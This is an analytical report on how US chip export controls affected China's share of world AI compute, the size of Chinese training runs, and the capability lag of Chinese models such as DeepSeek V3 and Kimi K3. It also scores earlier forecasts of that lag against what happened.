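In Epoch AI's separate dataset of individual AI clusters, China had 15% of the world's computing power in May 2025 and the United States had about three-quarters. The 15% isn't comparable with the 5% for December, because the cluster data cover only a fraction of the world's clusters, while the ownership data start from total sales. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the cluster data, warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's infrastructure is opaque. They are lower bounds on the amount of compute China has, but not on its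 share. If the dataset misses a larger fraction of American compute than of Chinese compute, China's true share is below 15%, as the broader counts suggest.

The ownership data are a better guide to the trend. In these data, China's share of the world's compute has fallen, while the combined share of the five biggest American owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Coverage before 2023 is weak, so an exact Chinese share for 2022 would be unreliable.

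A rough calculation indicates the size of the fall. The world's stock has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a stock of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 implies about 1.8 million at the end of 2023. By then China had legally imported about 218,000 H100e on ChinaTalk's figures, or 12% of the world stock. If the stock grew 3.0 or 3.6 times a year instead, the share would be 10% or 14%.

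Two years later, China's share from legal imports and Huawei's chips was less than 6%, roughly half what it had been. Including smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese makers, the share was close to 10%. That is a much smaller fall, and uncertainty in the starting figure could account for most of it.

The source of China's chips changed. In the year when Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800, China legally imported about 155,000 H100e, at least an eighth of what the world added. In 2024 and 2025 together, it legally imported about 245,000 H100e, just over 1% of the roughly 18 million the world added. Chinese factories, foreign factories working for Huawei, and smugglers supplied most of the rest of China's chips.

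The chips that China gets are also weaker. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute, according to 何, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

### Did the controls cause the fall?

China's share of the world's AI computing power fell because its own purchases slowed and everyone else's sped up. Increased American spending mattered more. Capital spending by the biggest US cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, the world's stock of computing power grew about elevenfold, while China's grew perhaps ninefold. China would have needed about 2.4 million H100e to keep a 12% share, but it ended up with about 2 million.

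The controls clearly limited Chinese purchases as well. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had supplied about 90% of China's AI compute before the controls, so rules aimed largely at its products affected nearly the whole market. Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s, by Epoch AI's calculation, and got about 220,000 H100e. At Aschenbrenner's figure of $20,000 to $25,000 per H100, the same money would have bought 720,000 to 900,000 H100s. The 2023 rule thus deprived China of at least half a million H100e that it had the money and the wish to buy. This probably overstates the practical loss a little, since the H100e measure understates the H20.

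Evidence beyond the H20 also suggests that China would have bought far more chips without the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing its R1 model in early 2025, presumably for lack of chips to run it. Buyers of smuggled chips paid well above list price and took legal risks to get them.

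AI Frontiers also argues that SMIC could have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after Taiwan's TSMC, if it had been able to buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. SMIC was about to receive its first in 2019 when the Dutch government, under American pressure, blocked the sale. The argument may be right, but the sale was blocked three years before the October 2022 rule, so China would probably still have had no EUV machines without that rule and its successor.

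Others can argue that China would have lagged anyway for lack of demand and capital. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. With so little revenue, they would struggle to match American spending. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused.

Neither fact is conclusive. Revenue depends partly on compute, since a company needs compute to serve more paying customers. The idle chips are often in medium-sized data centres that state-owned companies have run badly, so they are a poor guide to how many chips ByteDance or DeepSeek would buy. AI Frontiers suggests, on what it admits is weak evidence, that the controls encouraged some of this waste by making state companies think they ought to own AI chips.

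Beijing's policy is a stronger reason to doubt that American rules explain everything. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports, and the same happened with the H200. Erich Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 licensed H200s have entered mainland China. According to a Reuters report cited by Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the stored chips equal nearly a third of China's whole stock at the end of 2025. But these refusals began only in the second half of 2025, and they may be a reaction to the controls if Chinese leaders concluded that American supply was unreliable.

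Two rough calculations suggest how much computing power China might have had without the controls. If it had kept buying at its 2023 share, it would have reached about 2.4 million H100e by the end of 2025. If it had spent its H20 money on H100s and nothing else had changed, it would have had 2.5 to 2.7 million. Either total would have given China 12% to 14% of the world's stock instead of close to 10%. By these estimates, the controls could explain the whole fall in China's share since 2023 but only a small part of the American lead, which would still have been at least fivefold. The estimates are too low if Chinese companies, free to buy the best chips, would have joined the spending race that began in the United States.

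Extra Chinese purchases would also have left fewer chips for American buyers. By 2026, chip production could not keep up with demand, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), and new factories take years to build. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that the United States loses more compute than China gains from every H200 exported, because the same factories could make newer chips. When supply is this tight, a ban raises the American share as well as lowering the Chinese one.

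### Compute rented abroad

Chinese companies also rent a large and unknown amount of compute in other countries. This compute isn't part of China's stock but adds to what Chinese developers can use. ChinaTalk's median estimate is about 1.03 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest component of the estimate is compute from clusters in Southeast Asia, including one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia.

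Cassia King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a far wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The lower number comes from press reports of particular deals. For the upper one, King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide and subtracted the chips owned by Chinese buyers, those owned by companies that rent none out, and those used by American AI developers. That left about 9 million that anyone could rent. Chinese users cannot be renting all of them, so this is an upper bound, and King thinks the true number is probably near the bottom of the range.

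The range is wide because no rule has required cloud companies to report how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. In August 2026, a US agency was still trying to map these rentals, according to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026). A more recent IFP study, described in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), puts Chinese access to compute in October 2026 at 4.6 million H100e, about 1 million of it rented.

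Rented compute is easier to take away than chips in a Chinese data centre. BIS moved to close the rental loophole in November 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict enforcement against rentals and smuggling, together with an end to H200 licences, would widen the American lead in 2027 from 6 to 12 times the compute available to Chinese companies. That implies that Chinese companies would otherwise depend on those three channels for about half their compute.

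### How the forecasts about total compute score

DIGITIMES wrongly predicted that the 2022 rules would prevent China from buying or making high-performance chips. China legally bought about 116,000 H800s within a year. Sheehan's forecast of a "truly devastating" effect on access was much more accurate. Legal imports shrank to about 1% of the world's new compute in 2024 and 2025, though smuggling made up for much of the loss.

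Patel and colleagues forecast that China would have more than 1 million Nvidia chips of A100 class or better by the end of 2024. Legal sales of the A100, A800 and H800 came to about 435,000. Epoch AI's median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024 adds 169,000, for a total of about 600,000, or 60% of the forecast. The total would still fall short at the top of Epoch AI's interval for smuggling. The forecast was correct only if H20s count as A100 class.

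Those who predicted that China would fall behind were right about the direction. This is clear for chips bought legally or made by Huawei, because their combined share of the world's stock roughly halved in two years. It is less certain for all chips in China, because smuggling may have offset most of that fall.

China most likely held 8% to 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the United States held seven to nine times as much as China. Excluding smuggled chips and chips from smaller Chinese makers would put the US total at about fourteen times China's, while counting rented chips as Chinese would put it at about five times. The early forecasts of a wide gap included no figure for total compute, so they can't be credited with predicting its size.

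## Did the largest Chinese training runs fall behind?

The largest known US training run used about twenty times as much computation as the largest known Chinese one. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. ByteDance used about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Doubao-pro in 2024, and there is no good evidence of a clearly larger Chinese run since. A national chip shortage cannot fully explain the gap, because fewer than 10,000 H100s could finish a run of Doubao-pro's size in three months.

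### The largest runs, year by year

Most figures for training compute are estimates. The best ones multiply the developer's disclosed parameter and token counts by six, the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The 2022 figures in the table and the Chinese figure for 2023 were calculated this way. The others up to 2025 are from Epoch AI.

| Year of release | Largest known US run (FLOP) | Largest known Chinese run (FLOP) | US ÷ China | Basis |
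|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | PaLM (Google), 2.5 × 10²⁴ | GLM-130B (Tsinghua University), 3 × 10²³ | 8 | Parameters and tokens |
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google), 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Qwen-72B (Alibaba), 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 38 | US figure partly inferred from benchmark scores |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B (Meta), 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Doubao-pro (ByteDance), 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 | Parameters and tokens |
| 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI), 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Qwen3-Max (Alibaba), 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 33 | Both speculative |
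| 2026 | No estimate | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ | Unknown | Chinese token count assumed |

The 2025 row is the least certain. By Epoch AI's definition, a "speculative" figure could be up to 30 times too high or too low, and errors of that size could erase the gap. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, offers a more reliable comparison because xAI and Musk said a good deal about its hardware and training. Epoch AI estimates Grok 3's training compute at 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in one dataset and 4.6 × 10²⁶ in another, which is 14 to 18 times Doubao-pro's figure.

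One other Chinese model from 2024 may have used more training compute than Doubao-pro. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-4-Plus, from the Beijing company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), used 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It inferred this from the model's benchmark scores and the compute that other models had needed for similar scores. When Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it already knew, the average error was a factor of 2.2. The method overestimated all three Chinese models named in that test, by 13% for Qwen-2, 90% for Qwen-2.5 72B and a factor of 4.6 for DeepSeek-V2. It overestimates compute when a developer trains unusually efficiently. Doubao-pro is the safer choice for the Chinese record because its estimate comes from parameter and token counts.

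The apparent near parity in the 2024 row is partly an accident of release dates. No US developer released a known run larger than Gemini 1.0 Ultra that year, and Grok 3 came out two months into 2025. Doubao-pro also used far more compute than most Chinese models of its time. DeepSeek-V3, for example, came out in December 2024 and took only 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The gap can also be measured in time. OpenAI passed 10²⁵ FLOP with GPT-4 in March 2023, and the first Chinese model on Epoch AI's list to pass it was Zhipu's GLM-4, ten months later. Epoch AI lists Grok 3 as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Twenty-two months after Grok 3, no Chinese model is known to have passed that level.

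### Growth rates before and after January 2025

In January 2025 Epoch AI compared how fast training compute had grown in China and elsewhere. It took the ten largest models at each date from each group, kept the language models and fitted a trend to each group. Training compute in the Chinese group had grown by a factor of 2.9 a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8 a year elsewhere. With only the largest model in each group, the factors were 3.1 and 4.2.

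Epoch AI concluded that China was about two years behind, meaning that the Chinese trend would take two years to reach the level the rest of the world had already reached. At the Chinese growth rate of 2.9 times a year, that is a gap of about a factor of 8. The lag is shorter if measured by when the rest of the world was at the Chinese level, which was only about 16 months earlier because the rest of the world was growing faster. Another statistical fit gave a Chinese growth rate of 3.5 times a year and a catch-up time of a year and a half. Epoch AI also warned that it may have missed more Chinese models than models from elsewhere.

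The 2.9 growth rate began before the export controls, so the controls did not start the slow growth, though they may have helped to prolong it. Epoch AI's best fit puts the start of the current Chinese trend in October 2021, a year before the first rule, and the alternative fit puts it in April 2021.

Since then, the known Chinese runs have fallen well short of even the slower trend. If the largest run had kept growing by a factor of 3.1 a year from Doubao-pro's level at the end of 2024, it would have reached about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026. The largest 2026 runs whose compute outsiders can calculate used a tenth of that or less.

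### What is known about the 2026 models

DeepSeek has disclosed enough about its V4-Pro model to calculate its training compute directly. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. It uses only 49 billion of those parameters for each token, a design called a mixture of experts, which reduces the arithmetic needed. Six times 49 billion times 33 trillion gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times the figure for DeepSeek-V3 but less than half of GPT-4's.

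DeepSeek then moved to a smaller model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with only 8 or 16 billion parameters in use. Before the final stages of training, it performs about as well as V4-Pro did at the same point. It took less compute to train than V4-Pro, unless DeepSeek used at least three times as many tokens.

Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, may have taken more compute. It uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, according to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's data sheet for the model. Its predecessor, K2, used 32 billion and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). With as many tokens as K2, K3 would have taken 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the same as V4-Pro. With V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens, it would have taken 2.1 × 10²⁵, about the same as GPT-4 three years earlier. K3 would need more than 40 trillion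 tokens to exceed Doubao-pro's training compute.

These calculations leave out later stages of training, such as teaching a model to reason through problems. The omission is probably small compared with the other uncertainties. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 is 18% higher than its estimate for V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 on. Its estimate for the reasoning version of Kimi K2 is about 40% higher than the simple calculation for K2.

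Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing its weights, so outsiders cannot count its parameters as they can for K3. Epoch AI's list of runs above 10²⁵ FLOP goes only to mid-2025, so it covers neither Qwen4-Max nor ByteDance's later models. Alibaba or ByteDance could have done a much larger run than K3's.

Even less is known about recent US runs. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), there is little data on the training compute of closed models after early 2025. Grok 4 may therefore be the largest known run only because other developers don't publish their figures. If the training compute of the largest US run has grown since Grok 4 at the long-run rate of about five times a year, it is now close to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly 200 times Doubao-pro's.

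Growth may not have been that steady, however. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big US companies put much of their compute into experiments and more efficient methods. It adds that Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about an eighth of Grok 4's. Kimi K3 trails GPT-5 by a factor of only three to seven in training compute, so the twentyfold gap between record runs overstates the difference between these two flagship models.

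### Could a Chinese developer match Grok 4's run?

China has enough chips for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose that each H100 has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, that utilisation is 35% and that training lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

1. One H100 performs 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 million operations, or about 2.72 × 10²¹.
2. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ by 2.72 × 10²¹ gives about 184,000 H100s.

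That is about 9% of the roughly 2 million H100e in China at the end of 2025. Training for six months would halve the number to 92,000, and training for nine months would cut it to about 61,000. Epoch AI thinks runs longer than nine months don't make economic sense.

A country with a tenth of the world's compute can therefore still do one very large training run if a single developer can gather enough of the chips. The known Chinese runs are far below this limit. On the same assumptions, training Kimi K3 would take only about 7,600 H100s even at the higher compute figure, which is less than 0.4% of China's stock.

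The main obstacle is that China's chips are divided among many companies. OpenAI alone used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), nearly as much as all the chips in China combined. A run of 184,000 H100e would take about a tenth of OpenAI's compute, but nearly all the compute of a Chinese company that controlled a tenth of the national stock.

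Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, calculated that the Ascend chips Huawei planned to make in 2025 could in theory perform about 10²⁸ operations a year, enough for twenty training runs of Grok 4's size. They still thought the chips were probably not sufficient for leading models, because dozens of developers share them, many are used to run models for users, and large Ascend clusters have had poor utilisation. Start-ups can rent chips from cloud companies, but the two that Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* gives as examples, Alibaba and ByteDance, train competing models.

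China also has many different types of chips. The roughly 116,000 H800s that Chinese companies legally bought would be too few for the 90-day run. The same run on H20s would need about 1.2 million, most of the 1.5 million that China bought. If one run mixes types, the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds Ascend chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The site could complete a training run of Grok 4's size in about seven months at 35% utilisation, or in almost a year at 20%. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

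Developers also need most of their chips for other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models. At the same ratio, a Chinese developer that did one run of Grok 4's size a year would need about 450,000 H100e for research all year, nearly a quarter of China's stock. OpenAI used about as much compute to serve users as it did for research in 2025, and a Chinese developer that did the same would need twice as many chips. A follower can manage with fewer experiments because it can learn from the leaders what works, but it still has to serve its own customers.

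Chinese developers have complained about this shortage. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that US laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Consistent with his range, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the smaller Chinese companies Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

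### Which chips trained the Chinese models?

Blablová and Rahman found that developers had trained over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. The first of these models reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips was Spark 3.5, which the speech-technology company iFLYTEK released in January 2024. However, the count stops at 2024 and gives small models the same weight as large ones.

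Software is one reason for the preference. Nvidia launched CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips, twelve years before Huawei launched its equivalent, CANN. Developers complain that CANN crashes often and is poorly documented. Blablová and Rahman report that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for serving users and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

Ascend chips can handle a fairly large run, though. Huawei trained its Pangu Ultra model on them in 2025, using about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, three times as much as DeepSeek-V3 used. Huawei's disclosed runs used only several thousand chips each. At 35% utilisation, 8,000 of its Ascend 910B chips could complete a run the size of Pangu Ultra's in about four months.

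Most of the more recent signs of training on Chinese chips are hard to interpret. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs as well as serving popular models. Zhipu trained GLM-Image on Ascend chips, for example, but that model has only 16 billion parameters. Epoch AI's study of job postings estimates that Chinese laboratories' largest models are probably 10 to 100 times bigger.

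The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, and *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If the chips were as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C, 90 days of training at 35% utilisation would use about 10²⁶ FLOP, four times Doubao-pro's total. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much compute Meituan used. Kimi K2 also has a trillion parameters, and its training took only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

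It is unclear which chips trained Kimi K3. Moonshot's launch material mentions tests on Nvidia's H200 and on a chip from an unnamed "alternative vendor", according to Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena* (2026). The tests measured how well K3 writes software for chips, so they do not show which chips it was trained on. Moonshot did not say where the H200s were, and they may have been rented abroad.

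### Scoring the forecasts by run size

The LessWrong commenter who expected Chinese research to "stagnate" at Chinchilla's level was wrong. Within 14 months, Qwen-72B had used about twice Chinchilla's 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and Doubao-pro used about forty times Chinchilla's total. The same commenter later predicted that Chinese laboratories would keep going at higher cost but hit a ceiling, which looks better because the compute used in the largest known Chinese training run has barely grown since 2024. Moonshot still chose a 2.8-trillion-parameter design, so any ceiling is on compute rather than total parameters.

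Patel and colleagues' GPT-4 forecast for 2024 was roughly right about compute. ByteDance exceeded GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP that year, and Zhipu may have too. There is no sign yet that China is outbuilding the United States on the largest training clusters, which Aschenbrenner thought it might do, since Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2.

Forecasters who expected a wide gap were right about the largest training runs. The largest known US run used about 1.3 orders of magnitude more compute than the largest known Chinese run, and the best-supported estimates, for Grok 3 and Doubao-pro, imply a gap of 1.1 to 1.3. The Chinese lag is about three years, since Google passed Doubao-pro's level with Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023. An undisclosed run by ByteDance or Alibaba could shorten the lag considerably, while an undisclosed US run would widen the compute gap but not the lag.

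## Why did DeepSeek surprise those who expected a wide gap?

In December 2024 and January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released two models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the cut-down Nvidia chips whose sale to China had ended in October 2023. Some well-known observers had put China two or three years behind, but the measured lag was a matter of months. They correctly expected China to have less compute, but overestimated how much weaker that would make its models.

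### What V3 and R1 achieved

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compared V3 with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then leading models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was about as good as both overall. It was stronger in mathematics and competitive programming, slightly weaker than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at software engineering, and weaker than both on factual questions in English.

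Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, largely agreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from late January 2025. He wrote that V3 came close to US models 7 to 10 months older and cost a good deal less to train. He thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still much better at real-world coding. Amodei was not a neutral judge, since he runs a competitor and had called for stronger export controls a few weeks earlier.

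DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It made R1 by adding a stage of reinforcement learning to V3, in which the model works through problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that leads to correct ones. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with o1-preview in September 2024. R1 drew far more attention than V3, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, but Amodei considered R1 less interesting because developers had only just begun to scale up this kind of training. Raising the spending on it from $0.1 million to $1 million still brought huge gains, so any company with a strong enough starting model could then make a good reasoning model. He expected this to change quickly as spending rose.

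### The compute and the $5.6 million

V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the calculation is:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI gives almost the same figure, 3.4 × 10²⁴. That is less than a sixth of its estimate for GPT-4, which was 21 months older, and about an eighth of its speculative estimate for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

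DeepSeek's cost figure comes from multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage of V3's training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training, such as following instructions | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

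The chip-hours are consistent with the compute. The main stage took 54 days on 2,048 chips, so each chip must have averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly a third of an H800's peak on 16-bit numbers. That would be fairly ordinary for H100s, which have full-speed links between chips.

The $5.576 million covers only the final run. DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and trial runs on the model's design, methods and data, which can cost far more. If DeepSeek used a tenth of its research compute for final runs, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI did in 2024, the chip time behind V3 would have cost about $56 million. Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion, though he could not confirm them. The V3 cluster would be 4% of that total.

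Many commentators compared V3's $5.6 million with the billions that US companies spend in total. Amodei objected that this compares one training run with a whole company's budget. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. At $30 million, for example, it would have cost about five times as much as V3.

### How DeepSeek saved compute

The largest saving came from the mixture-of-experts design. V3 has 671 billion parameters, most of them in groups called experts, and a small routing calculation picks eight experts to process each token. A conventional model of the same size would use every parameter for every token, so training it on the same text would take about 18 times as much arithmetic.

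The design works badly if most tokens go to the same few experts, because the chips that hold the others then sit idle. To spread the work, DeepSeek added a small bonus or penalty to each expert's routing score. After each training step, the system lowered this adjustment for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic on 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which in theory doubles a chip's speed and saves memory. But 8 bits can represent only 256 values, so if one number in a large group is far bigger than the rest, scaling the whole group to fit it pushes the small numbers towards zero. DeepSeek therefore scaled numbers in small groups, some of only 128, so that an outlier affected only its own group. It moved running totals into a more precise format at short intervals and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in higher precision throughout.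 In trials on two smaller models, a standard measure of prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the result with 16-bit numbers.

The third problem was communication, because the experts sit on different chips and tokens have to move between them. Without special measures, V3's chips would have spent about as much time exchanging data as calculating. Each server held eight H800s, connected by links that carried 160 GB/s by DeepSeek's figures, while the network between servers carried only 50 GB/s. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crossed the slower network once for each server, and the faster links within the server then passed it to the right chips. A scheduling method called DualPipe ran the calculations for one batch of data while another batch was in transit, which removed nearly all the waiting.

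These measures were partly a response to the export controls. The 2022 rule had led Nvidia to slow the links inside the server. DeepSeek saved enough memory to avoid tensor parallelism, a way of splitting single calculations across chips that depends heavily on those links. But the network between servers, which is slower than the links inside them, was no worse than that of an H100 cluster, so a company with unrestricted chips would have gained from much of the same work. V3 also bears out Patel and colleagues' 2023 argument that the H800's slower links would do little harm to training.

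### What forecasters expected, and the measured lag

Toner, Xiao and Ding (June 2023) wrote in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that Chinese language models lagged behind American ones and depended in large part on American research. They saw no sign that China was "poised to surge ahead", even if new regulation slowed US companies. They were right about which country was ahead, as every model that led Epoch AI's index of capabilities from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American.

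In October 2023, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, put China "a couple years behind" and said that it was having trouble keeping up after losing access to the best chips, according to the Harvard Gazette (2023). He still predicted that China would win in the end. By May 2024 he estimated that the United States was two to three years ahead, and Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI* lists chip shortages and sanctions among China's difficulties. In a Bloomberg interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*, he called a lead of that size "an eternity".

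Schmidt changed his mind before V3 came out. In November 2024 he said that the United States had expected to hold China back by restricting hardware, and that "it worked for a while", but that Chinese companies seemed to have found enough chips (The Harvard Crimson, 2024). He told Bloomberg that his estimate of two to two and a half years had been wrong, according to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*. He changed his mind because of Alibaba's Qwen and another model, probably Tencent's Hunyuan, whose name is garbled in the transcript. People who followed Chinese models closely could already see that the gap was small before DeepSeek made it famous.

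Epoch AI measures the gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model's score and finds how long ago the best US model was last at or below it. From 2023 to 2025 the lag averaged seven months. The longest lag was 14 months, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, and the shortest was four months.

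Schmidt's two to three years was therefore far too high. The lag peaked at 14 months, 40% to 60% of his figure, in the same month he gave it. Typical index scores are uncertain by about three points either way, and the best US score rose by about one point a month in 2025, so an error of that size would shift the lag by about three months, which is too little to explain the difference. A better defence of Schmidt is that he had more in mind than benchmarks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic its money. If that is right, Chinese models in early 2025 were further behind in usefulness than in test scores.

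Forecasters who expected the export controls to have little effect on capability did better. Patel and colleagues' forecast that Chinese companies could beat GPT-4 in 2024 proved correct, because by December Qwen, Tencent's model and DeepSeek's V3 had all drawn comparisons with the best American models.

The lag has since shortened. Most 2026 measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This is a reasonable substitute for comparing Chinese models with US ones, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and leading US ones are closed. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

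*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on that index. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 was released, but it had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, so the real delay was 52 days.

| Source | What it compares | Date | Lag |
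|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best US models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| NDTV, citing the UK institute | Chinese open-weight and closed frontier models | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| NDTV, citing the UK institute | The same | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | DeepSeek-R1 at release | January 2025 | 130 days |
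| Raschka | Kimi K3 when its weights came out | 2026 | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Release-day figures understate the average lag, because the lag then grows every day until the next Chinese release. On 23 October, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis measure, the Intelligence Index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and three points behind Claude Opus 5.5, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Six weeks later it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Epoch AI's daily average avoids this problem.

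The data has two other gaps. Raschka points out that US companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released, which would make the true lag longer. But comparisons of open-weight models leave out Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max. If it is better than K3.1 Pro, China's lag is shorter than the table suggests.

The lag also varies by skill. In October 2026 the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In July of that year, US and British government institutes tested whether models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top US models averaged 76.2%.

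### Why less compute did not mean much weaker models

Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by about a factor of four a year. If the compute needed falls equally fast, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, roughly China's position in total compute, would reach each level of quality 20 months late. A developer with a twentieth, roughly China's position in the largest training runs, would reach it 26 months late. Someone who knew the compute gap exactly could therefore have predicted a lag close to Schmidt's two to three years.

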